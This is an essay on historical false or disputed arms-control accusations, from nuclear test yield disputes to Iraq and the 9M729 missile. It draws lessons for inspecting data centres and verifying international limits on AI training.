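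The measurement has two steps, as van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain. Seismologists first measure the P waves, the compressional waves that reach a station first, and average the readings from many stations into a magnitude, m<sub>b</sub>. They then convert the magnitude into a yield Y, in kilotons, with a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

m<sub>b</sub> = A + B log₁₀ Y + bias correction

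The United States took the constants A and B from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs much less, so a Soviet explosion produced larger P waves at distant stations than an American explosion of the same yield. The bias correction is supposed to remove this difference.

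In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, Sykes (1991) used a difference of about 0.35 magnitude units and obtained this formula for the south-western part of the Soviet site:

m<sub>b</sub> = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ Y

A legal test of 150 kilotons there has a magnitude of 4.48 + 0.79 × 2.18 = 6.20. An analyst who treats the site as if it were in Nevada will use a constant of 4.13, which is 0.35 too low. This gives log₁₀ Y = (6.20 − 4.13) / 0.79 = 2.62, or a yield of about 420 kilotons, nearly three times the true yield. Readings from more stations would not correct the error, because it is systematic.

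American scientists had seen this error in one of their own tests. In 1965, the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion, called LONGSHOT, on an Alaskan island. The Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect in April 1976, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977, the Air Force's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives the official correction as 0.2 and attributes it to "bureaucratic fiat", because the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for the site in Kazakhstan.

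Even with Sykes's smaller figure of 0.35, a correction of 0.2 leaves an error of 0.15, which makes a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 230 kilotons. The panel's effort to avoid missing violations had made legal tests near the limit likely to look illegal. Inspectors who assume that every data centre uses its chips very efficiently would make the same choice.

From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Officials also misused the random error in the measurements. The government said its yield estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test had less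 than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. It was just as likely to measure above 600, so a government planning to cheat could not count on the error to hide the violation.

In June 1988, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency testified that the aim was to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. The director said the United States could not yet do so, and "that is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". By this reasoning, any country could be judged a likely violator because the instruments used to monitor it were poor.

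The accusers also made a political argument. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* claimed that the Carter administration used the 1977 correction to avoid a confrontation with Moscow, since it lowered the estimated yields of tests that had looked like 300 kilotons. The timing was convenient, but independent evidence supported the correction. The hot rock beneath Nevada barely affects Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface. When Evernden and Marsh compared yields estimated from P-waves and Rayleigh waves for 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected P-wave estimates were three to four times higher. A correction of about 0.45 brought the two into rough agreement for the tests in Kazakhstan.

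Sykes estimated that five Soviet explosions between 1976 and mid-1988 had yields of 157 to 170 kilotons, slightly above the 150-kiloton limit. Random error alone would put the estimates for about half of all 150-kiloton tests above 150. Sykes concluded that the whole series was consistent with compliance, but acknowledged that the method could not rule out a violation of 10% or less. The treaty also allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year. The charge of large violations was therefore wrong, but the seismic record cannot show whether a particular test reached 160 kilotons.

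### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. The speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure one explosion at its test site in this way.

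*The New York Times* reported that the American and Soviet measuring cables at the test in Kazakhstan gave yields of 115 and 122 kilotons. These yields were consistent with the seismic formula that Sykes and a colleague had derived from explosions elsewhere and corrected for geology.

The American test in Nevada was more awkward. CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. The State Department declared the test "in conformity" with the treaty, and an American ambassador said that neither side had a problem with it. This was reasonable, because the Reagan administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a reading of 163 was compatible with a true yield anywhere from 125 to 212 kilotons. But Washington had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

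After that, the US government softened its charge but did not retract it. In its first report on Soviet compliance, in February 1990, the Bush administration no longer called violations "likely" and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The experiment may have contributed to the change, but there was other new evidence too. The two governments had exchanged data on past tests in June 1988, and a Soviet journal published the yields of many older explosions in 1989. The US government refused to release the yields Moscow had given it, even though Moscow had agreed to publication, so independent seismologists could not use them to check the accusation.

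It is harder to establish whether the accusers acted in bad faith. *Lies that stopped a test ban*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, claims that the charges "were known to be false when first made". Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some people in government saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues, because time spent arguing about it would help stave off a complete test ban. That is good evidence of a motive for prolonging the dispute, but it does not show that the officials who made the accusation disbelieved it. The panel's half-sized correction gave them estimates that seemed to support the accusation.

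Seismic monitoring lost credibility first. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification, and a number of senators said this was because nobody could measure Soviet explosions with adequate confidence. The United States, which had made the accusations, lost credibility later, at least among specialists. When the Trump administration accused Russia of forbidden low-yield tests, a writer at Arms Control Wonk (2019) thought the charge might be true but cited the false charges of the 1980s as a reason for caution. We can't infer from one blog post how many governments remembered those charges.

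### An earthquake in the Kara Sea

In August 1997, the United States accused Russia of a nuclear test because of an earthquake. Both countries had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the year before. Smith (1997) reconstructed the episode in a *Washington Post* article, *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*. American satellites had photographed technicians at Russia's test site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, lowering equipment into the ground and running cables to nearby buildings. An intelligence analyst called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for earlier nuclear tests. On the 16th, seismic stations recorded a tremor of magnitude 3.5.

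The activity had an innocent explanation. Moscow told Washington that it was conducting weapons experiments without nuclear fission. The treaty allows such experiments, in which scientists use ordinary explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) says the preparations are nearly identical to those for a real test. The United States was doing similar experiments in Nevada and had turned down a suggestion to let international observers watch.

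Seismologists locate a tremor using the gap between the arrival of its P waves and its slower shear waves, or S waves. The gap grows with distance, so a single station gives the distance to the tremor but not its direction. The United States monitored Novaya Zemlya from a Finnish station that happened to be almost equally far from the test site and the earthquake, so the gap matched the one from the last Soviet test there, in October 1990. Data from a second Finnish station, at Kevo, would have shown that the match was a coincidence. The gap there was about eight seconds longer than in 1990, which put the tremor at least 80 kilometres from the test site.

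The relative strength of two types of seismic wave also pointed to an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards and produces strong P waves, while an earthquake, in which rock slides along a fault, produces relatively strong S waves. In *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, Richards and Kim (1997) compared the Kevo recording with those of earlier nuclear tests and found that its P waves were too weak for an explosion. They also noted an aftershock about four hours later. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but they would not be detectable after a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya.

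About an hour after the tremor, a prototype of the treaty's international data centre in Arlington, Virginia, correctly located it at sea, and the centre's experts confirmed the location within days. But the centre's job was to give data to governments, which would decide for themselves whether an event was an explosion.

The US government handled the evidence badly. On 18 August, about ten specialists from different agencies met at the CIA's request. They discarded the signals from stations in Russia and Sweden because they considered the sensors poorly calibrated. From the remaining data, they concluded that the tremor was probably at sea but could have been at the test site. In its alert to policymakers, the CIA left out this doubt, stated that the event had occurred at the test site, and gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test. Two days later, the United States formally complained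 to Moscow. Intelligence officials told Smith that they could not explain the mistake in the alert.

The charge became public at the end of August. Russia's atomic energy minister answered that there had been "an ordinary earthquake" in the Kara Sea, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Denies Nuclear Test* (1997). Russia demanded an apology, RFE/RL reports. Norwegian scientists had already told the Pentagon on 21 August that the event was offshore. In September, British government scientists compared it to an earlier earthquake in the same sea. A classified US Air Force study found that it was most likely a small earthquake about 130 kilometres from the test site, according to Nilsen (1997).

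Washington took much longer to withdraw the charge than to make it. In early September, a new classified report distinguished the tremor from the activity at the test site. That month, Defense Department officials objected to a planned talk by the data centre's director on the centre's analysis, and the organisers cancelled it. In mid-October, a National Security Council official was still saying that the event was "more likely than not explosive". The official revision came on 4 November, eleven weeks after the complaint, in a CIA statement titled *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997). An outside panel had concluded that the tremor "was not nuclear" and almost certainly had nothing to do with the test site, but the statement still left open whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. The seismologist Lynn Sykes disagreed, and in the Arms Control Association's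 *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) he describes a strong consensus among experts in four Western countries that it was a small earthquake.

The CIA's statement said the episode demonstrated how hard it is to identify very small tests. Richards and Kim drew nearly the opposite conclusion, because the network had located a small earthquake quickly even though its nearest station was out of service that day. They estimated that seismologists could monitor the Russian site down to magnitude 3, equivalent to about 50 tonnes of explosive in close contact with the rock. They also observed that some people were using the event to question whether anyone could verify the treaty at all. This put some of the blame for the CIA's error on the monitoring system, although the system's data had contradicted the CIA.

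It is uncertain how much damage this did. The Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, but senators had many reasons, and there is no evidence that the Kara Sea event affected any votes. Suspicion of Russia did outlive the correction. The Congressional Research Service (2001), which advises Congress, still reported in March of that year that some people suspected a low-yield Russian test in August 1997. They may have meant the activity on the island rather than the tremor. That suspicion would be even harder to remove, because seismic data cannot show what happened in an experiment too small to register.

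Better sensors detect more of these coincidences. The prototype centre was already locating nearly 100 seismic events a day in 1998. Van der Vink and colleagues note that stations recorded four earthquakes at the Nevada test site on the day of one American experiment. An AI inspectorate with many sensors would have the same difficulty. It might learn of a large, unexplained chip purchase in the same week that a data centre's power use jumped, and treat two unrelated events as one secret training run.

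### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

The most recent dispute concerns a tremor too small for its cause to be determined from the monitoring network's data. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty, according to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves.

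Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO (2026), responded the same day that its network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. He added that the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

On 17 February, the State Department's Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from around Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 450 miles away. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion" (NPR, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). In a second statement that day, Floyd said that the CTBTO network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so their cause could not be determined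 with confidence from this data alone (CTBTO, 2026).

The two CTBTO statements are compatible, but a newspaper reader could have thought the first cleared China, when the network could not have ruled out a test that small. The second might then have looked like a retreat under American pressure, although Floyd was giving more detail about the same data. A monitoring body can avoid such misreadings by saying in the first sentence of a statement what it could not have detected.

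Independent seismologists did not share Yeaw's certainty. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, found a small signal at the right time with strong P waves relative to its S waves, as expected from an explosion. But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station records them, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It also could not determine the location precisely. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. If they are right, one explosion could not have caused both, but with signals this weak they may be far off.

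The size of the tremor does not show whether it was a nuclear test either. On Richards and Kim's scale for Novaya Zemlya, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to roughly 25 tonnes of explosive in close contact with the rock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences which found that muffling an explosion, known as decoupling, could reduce its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock such as the granite at Lop Nur. A decoupled nuclear test of 500 to 1,000 tonnes could therefore have produced the same signal as a 25-tonne explosion or a very small earthquake. This calculation is itself uncertain because it applies a formula for Novaya Zemlya to Lop Nur, and applying one test site's formula to another was the mistake behind the accusations of the 1980s.

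China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this immediately before making the allegation. Neither a motive to accuse nor China's denial settles whether the charge is true. But the evidence is weak for an accusation with such high stakes. According to Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Russia has said that it will test if the United States does.

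So far there is little evidence that the allegation has damaged the credibility of either the accuser or the monitoring system. Outside experts declined to endorse the American conclusion, but they did not show that it was wrong, and no survey or vote has measured what other governments believe. In October, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on an American experiment meant to help identify muffled tests. The experiment may help analysts interpret the next suspicious tremor, though they will again have to allow for differences in the rock.

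It is still unknown whether the 2020 event was an explosion and, if so, whether it was nuclear. The treaty allows on-site inspections to resolve such disputes, but only after it enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including by the United States and China.

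## Accusations based on secret intelligence

Independent seismologists could dispute the charges about nuclear tests because stations in many countries had recorded the same tremors. When an accusation is based on an agent's report, an intercepted call or a copied document, usually only the accuser and a few allies have seen the evidence.

An AI monitoring body would still need such evidence. Its inspectors can compare a declared data centre with its declaration, but somebody has to tell them where to look for an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones, and national intelligence is one of their six layers of verification. Intelligence agencies can start without waiting for a treaty or new hardware. Inspectors can miss a lot without a tip. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that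 most of Iraq's biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

Governments are reluctant to share secret intelligence. A satellite photograph reveals how much detail the satellite can capture, and if only six people knew a fact, the accused government can work out whom to question. A state may therefore give the monitoring body only its conclusion, or lend it a document on condition that no one else sees it. Inspectors then cannot tell whether reports from two governments come from the same informant, in which case the second report adds nothing. They also cannot show the evidence to the accused, who might have an innocent explanation.

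### What inspectors learn besides compliance

The accused state also has secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that could arm in secret and one that watches it and can respond with sanctions, an attack or an arms build-up of its own. For an agreement between them to work, monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much about the watched state's defences that the watching state would do better by attacking or building up its own arms.

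The first requirement can be written as an inequality. Let λ be the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. The programme costs k, and success is worth G more to the cheater than getting caught. S is the largest reward that the watching state can afford to offer for compliance. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, an agreement can hold only if:

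[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, because the deal ends if monitoring detects the programme or if the programme succeeds and becomes public. The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain. If λ is 20%, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, the inequality becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 7, so monitoring has to detect at least 63% of attempts.

Suppose satellites and spies would detect only 30%. The watched state could let in inspectors to make up the difference, and if inspections revealed nothing else, Coe and Vaynman prove that some level of access would always support a deal. But inspectors might also learn where to aim missiles or whom to recruit. If the watched state can safely tolerate only enough access for 50% detection, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. (The example is simplified, since access would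 also change what each side could expect if the deal broke down.)

In this model, monitoring can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain. Even so, the model explains why a compliant state might refuse an inspection and look guilty. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. One minister feared that exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" would lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A government today might likewise refuse to let inspectors into a data centre because many of the chips there do not work.

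Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. The INF Treaty allowed narrower inspections. American inspectors at Votkinsk used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

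For AI, the essay in War on the Rocks proposes a similar principle, which it calls filterability. Inspectors should receive the answer to the compliance question separately from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected, kept and disclosed. It is unknown whether this can work against a determined government. One cluster of chips may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Even a series of routine summary reports could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how often its chips fail, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them again later with better AI.

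Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic. In *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that verification has worked before when the technology was easy to distinguish from civilian uses and not integrated into the wider economy, and that a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions. That may be true of a dedicated project with its own buildings, but to verify a limit on the size of training runs, inspectors would have to enter data centres that also do ordinary work.

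An international body could in principle avoid the trade-off by inspecting every site and reporting only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it. One side might fear that the body would conceal evidence of cheating, and the other might fear that its rival had placed spies among the inspectors.

### The Yinhe

In July 1993, US intelligence agencies concluded that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was carrying two ingredients of poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. John Tkacik, who headed China analysis in the State Department's intelligence bureau, later recalled that "we thought this was solid gold intelligence" (van Heijst 2018, *Spy vs Spy*).

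Some officials wondered whether China was setting a trap, and the CIA worried that the Chinese would get rid of the evidence if Washington told them about it. American diplomats therefore began by asking the foreign ministry whether selling such a chemical abroad would break Chinese law, and the ministry said it would. The diplomats did not make the accusation until the ship had left Chinese waters, when it was too late for Beijing to check the cargo quietly in port.

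Secretary of State Warren Christopher then overstated the intelligence. "We have reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board that ship," he said, according to The Independent's *US cargo threat*. The agencies had reported only ingredients for such weapons. The CIA made a similar mistake four years later, when its alert about the Kara Sea earthquake left out the analysts' doubts.

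American warships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe*, which spent about three weeks stranded in international waters. China at first refused an inspection, saying it had given its word about a sovereign ship. President Jiang Zemin repeated the denial to visiting members of Congress, and China offered to have the cargo checked at Dubai, The Independent reported. The two governments eventually settled on the Saudi port of Dammam. Chinese and Saudi officials searched the ship there with the help of American experts, about 23 of them from the CIA by Tkacik's count. They opened the suspect container first, found "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff", and then opened all the others. On 4 September, representatives of the three governments signed a statement that the ship carried no chemical weapons materials.

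These terms made the result hard to dispute, because the accuser, the accused and a third country had all inspected the same containers. American officials suggested that the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals earlier, but directors of the shipping line called this "absolutely impossible" in the South China Morning Post's *Legal action threat over Yinhe search*. The crew would have had to do so without being seen by the US Navy at sea or by the American attachés who, according to Tkacik, watched the ship throughout its 12-hour stop in Jakarta.

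China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages. The State Department called the incident "unfortunate" and declined both demands, according to the South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light*. American officials said they had acted in good faith on intelligence from multiple sources.

Those sources may all have been wrong about the ship's cargo because they were accurately reporting an outdated loading list. Stanford University News Service reported in 1994 that Di Hua, a former Chinese missile engineer working at Stanford, had heard from contacts in China that the chemicals were on the original list but that Chinese customs had prohibited their export. An agent in the port, an intercepted message and a copy of the list could then have confirmed one another without anyone having seen the cargo. Nobody has established that this happened, and Tkacik said his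 colleagues never worked out whether they had been unlucky or deceived. An AI monitoring body could make the same mistake if several informants told it about a planned training run that a company had since cancelled.

Chinese officials immediately used the case to dispute another US accusation. Washington had just imposed sanctions over the alleged sale of M-11 missile parts to Pakistan. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reports that Chinese officials and journalists deliberately used the same language about both accusations, to suggest that US intelligence, having been wrong about the ship, could also be wrong about the missiles. The inference is weak, because the two accusations rested on different evidence. The missile accusation was probably true. In 2000, the US government formally concluded that Chinese organisations had helped Pakistan's missile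 programme, and China promised not to give such help in future.

Tkacik said in 2001 that the Chinese had cited the *Yinhe* ever since to dismiss American intelligence. Di argued that Washington should have warned Beijing privately. In other later accounts, the complaint is less about bad intelligence than about American power. In 2004, Joseph Cheng and Ngok King-lun wrote that many Chinese saw the incident as American hegemony and later viewed the 2001 collision between a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter near Hainan in the same light. Chinese media also claim that the United States cut off the ship's satellite navigation, and they cite this "unforgettable humiliation" as a reason China built its own system, BeiDou. Chinese engineers had proposed such a system a decade before the incident, so it was at most one reason among several.

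The false accusation did not turn China against verification. Jiang chose a conciliatory policy towards Washington although hardliners at home called it weak, and in 1997 China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened its chemical industry to international inspectors. But an agency that has been wrong in public may keep quiet about the next real violation. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that the embarrassment would "make everyone super-cautious" about pursuing weapons sales, according to the Los Angeles Times article *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

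### Kumchang-ri

The next accusation came in 1998, when US intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility inside a mountain at Kumchang-ri. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea had promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs, so a new reactor at the site would have broken the deal.

North Korea said it used the site to store food, and it demanded $300 million to let the Americans in, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*. Washington refused to pay but insisted on more than one visit, as the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (1999) shows. In March 1999, the two governments agreed that the Americans could conduct the visit "in the manner the US deemed necessary", which included measuring and filming every underground area at the main complex and photographing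 agreed buildings above ground. The Americans could also return a year later.

Fourteen Americans spent most of three days at the site in May. They found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex, most of it still bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The Acronym Institute's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the official conclusion that the site did not "at present" violate the agreement. A second team found it unchanged in May 2000, according to the U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000).

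The United States thanked North Korea for its cooperation but did not apologise. It is less clear whether it paid for access. Washington agreed to a pilot project to help North Korea grow potatoes, and said its large food shipments were purely humanitarian, the Arms Control Association reported. GAO (2000), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes the potato scheme as the first bilateral aid project in North Korea with US government support. After the inspection, according to NTI, the country received 600,000 tons of food through the World Food Program and other organisations. That food was worth about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded. Some newspapers reported a confidential document that promised food in exchange for access, according to the Arms Control Association.

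China asked for money after the search and got nothing, while North Korea bargained beforehand and probably gained something. Another accused government might conclude that it should refuse access until it is offered something in return. Compensation can be fair, since opening a sensitive site is a real burden on a compliant state. But it also rewards a government for making an innocent site look suspicious, and it lets critics say that the inspectors' access was bought.

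The visit to the tunnels at Kumchang-ri showed that the accusation about the site was wrong, but it did not clear North Korea of the general suspicion behind it. North Korea's state news agency declared that the visit had put the United States in "an embarrassing position", the Acronym Institute reported. Critics replied that the tunnels could still become a nuclear facility later. The general suspicion proved correct in 2010, when North Korea showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant at another location.

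A delay of several months did little harm at Kumchang-ri, because inspectors could see from the bare rock that nobody had built a reactor there. The same delay would matter far more for AI, because a company could use the time to remove its chips from a building, or to delete the records of a training run and run ordinary work on the same chips. An inspection that late could neither confirm the accusation nor clear an honest operator.

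### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the removal of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM borrowed many of its experts from governments and relied on those governments for intelligence on where to look.

The United States was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had also used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

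Inspectors could not easily avoid the places that Saddam most wanted to protect. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him, so an inspector who questioned its officers about weapons might learn how to get past the guards. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed were at sites like these. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discussed whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

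Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It had also spent years deceiving inspectors, so the officials had good reason to be suspicious, but they were wrong to overlook regime security as another possible motive.

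Espionage was only one reason UNSCOM lost access. Iraq had stopped cooperating before the newspaper reports appeared, and the inspectors withdrew in December 1998 just before American and British air strikes. But the reports made Iraq's complaints about spying believable, and inspectors did not return for almost four years. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose staff worked for the UN instead of their own governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give the inspectors intelligence without receiving any in return.

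Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. This claim is too confident. They note that American investigators searched the whole country at modest cost after the invasion, but those investigators worked under an occupying army. The United States also wanted a different government in Iraq, and it is unclear whether any inspection result would have changed that.

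### The claims of 2002 and 2003

By 2002, US intelligence agencies had little direct evidence that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman, citing an official inquiry, report that the agencies' conclusion that it was doing so was almost entirely a presumption. The agencies thought Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence did not surprise them. A compliant state cannot defend itself against this reasoning, because a failure to find weapons is taken only as confirmation that the state hides them well.

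In January 2003, President George W. Bush made a claim specific enough to test when he told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. Since October 2002, the US government had held copies of letters that appeared to document a sale by Niger, but it did not give them to the IAEA until February. The agency's experts soon found crude errors. One letter bore the signature of a foreign minister who had left office more than ten years before the letter's date. On 7 March, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

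After the forgery was exposed, the British government said that its claim rested on separate intelligence, which it did not give to the IAEA. A British inquiry later called the claim well-founded, while the White House admitted in July 2003 that the sentence should not have been in the speech. The IAEA had needed only the letters and public information to show that the letters were forged, but it could not check the separate intelligence without seeing it.

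The inspectors' other reports were more cautious than the governments' claims. ElBaradei said the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The agency also concluded that aluminium tubes which Washington linked to uranium enrichment were probably meant for rockets. Blix told the Council in February that the truck movements in an American satellite image might have been routine. He did not clear Iraq, because large quantities of old chemical and biological weapons remained unaccounted for, but he warned against assuming that they still existed. On 7 March, he estimated that the remaining work would take months, but the invasion began less than two weeks later.

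The episodes in Iraq damaged governments and inspectors differently. In the 1990s, the United States misused the UNSCOM inspectorate, which lost its reputation for independence and was then disbanded. In 2003, the American and British governments made the false claims, and mainly their own credibility suffered. The IAEA's reputation improved, and it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with ElBaradei in 2005, but its correct findings had not prevented the war. Days before the invasion, Vice President Dick Cheney had said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The agency had to decide again how far to trust foreign intelligence when its Board later considered Iran's nuclear programme.

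If a government announces that its own intelligence points to a secret training run, and inspectors find nothing, the government takes most of the blame. But if an AI monitoring body has already adopted the claim as its own finding, it shares the blame for a mistake it had no means of detecting.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

Secrecy can also make a true accusation look false. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that violated this ban. It did not publish its evidence, and it did not name the missile in public for more than three years. Russia denied the charge and complained that it had received no proof. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so inspectors could not check the accusation.

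The US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, gave a fuller account in November 2018. The treaty allowed a state to test a sea-based or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said that Russia had first flown the missile, the 9M729, well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then flown the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could look legal alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Coats told the public what pattern of tests to look for, but not how American agencies knew that both tests had used the same missile.

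Russia responded in January 2019 by showing journalists and foreign officers a launcher and a container for the missile, which it said had a range of 480 kilometres. The United States stayed away and said, correctly, that such a display could not establish the missile's range, which depends on the fuel and engine inside. But people watching at home saw that Russia had put equipment on display while the United States would not produce its evidence.

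The charge was probably true. The Netherlands said that its own intelligence supported it, and in December 2018 all the NATO allies backed the American conclusion. In October 2025, six years after the treaty had collapsed, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and Reuters cited a Ukrainian military source who said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reasons to make the claim, but other governments can examine missile debris.

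The alleged Chinese nuclear test of 2020 is now in a similar position. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* notes that US intelligence has many sources beyond the public evidence. This is a reason not to dismiss the charge, but it doesn't justify accepting it, since a government with a weak case could also claim to have undisclosed evidence.

How easily inspectors can test an AI accusation will depend on what it alleges. A claim that a particular warehouse contains 10,000 undeclared chips is like the claim about the *Yinhe*, because inspectors can search the place. A claim that a company exceeded the training limit last spring is closer to the 9M729 case, because the chips look the same afterwards and the proof may be an internal message that would expose the person who copied it. Current disputes over smuggled chips and copied models raise the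 same difficulty.

### Whistleblowers in AI companies

Employees could fill some of these gaps. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes need no new technology and have precedents. In their design, staff would be given an incentive to report violations, confidentially and within narrow limits. They say it is hard to know how well this would work because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

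A reward can attract false reports as well as true ones. Suppose an agreement covers 100 data centres, and one of them hosts a hidden training run. Without rewards, there might be a 50% chance that somebody reports the violation and a 1% chance of an invented report at each compliant site. The monitoring body could expect 0.5 true reports and about 1 false one, so each report would have a 34% chance of being true. If a large reward raised these chances to 90% and 10%, the body would be much more likely to hear about the violation, but it would also expect about 10 invented reports, and each report would have only an 8% chance of being true.

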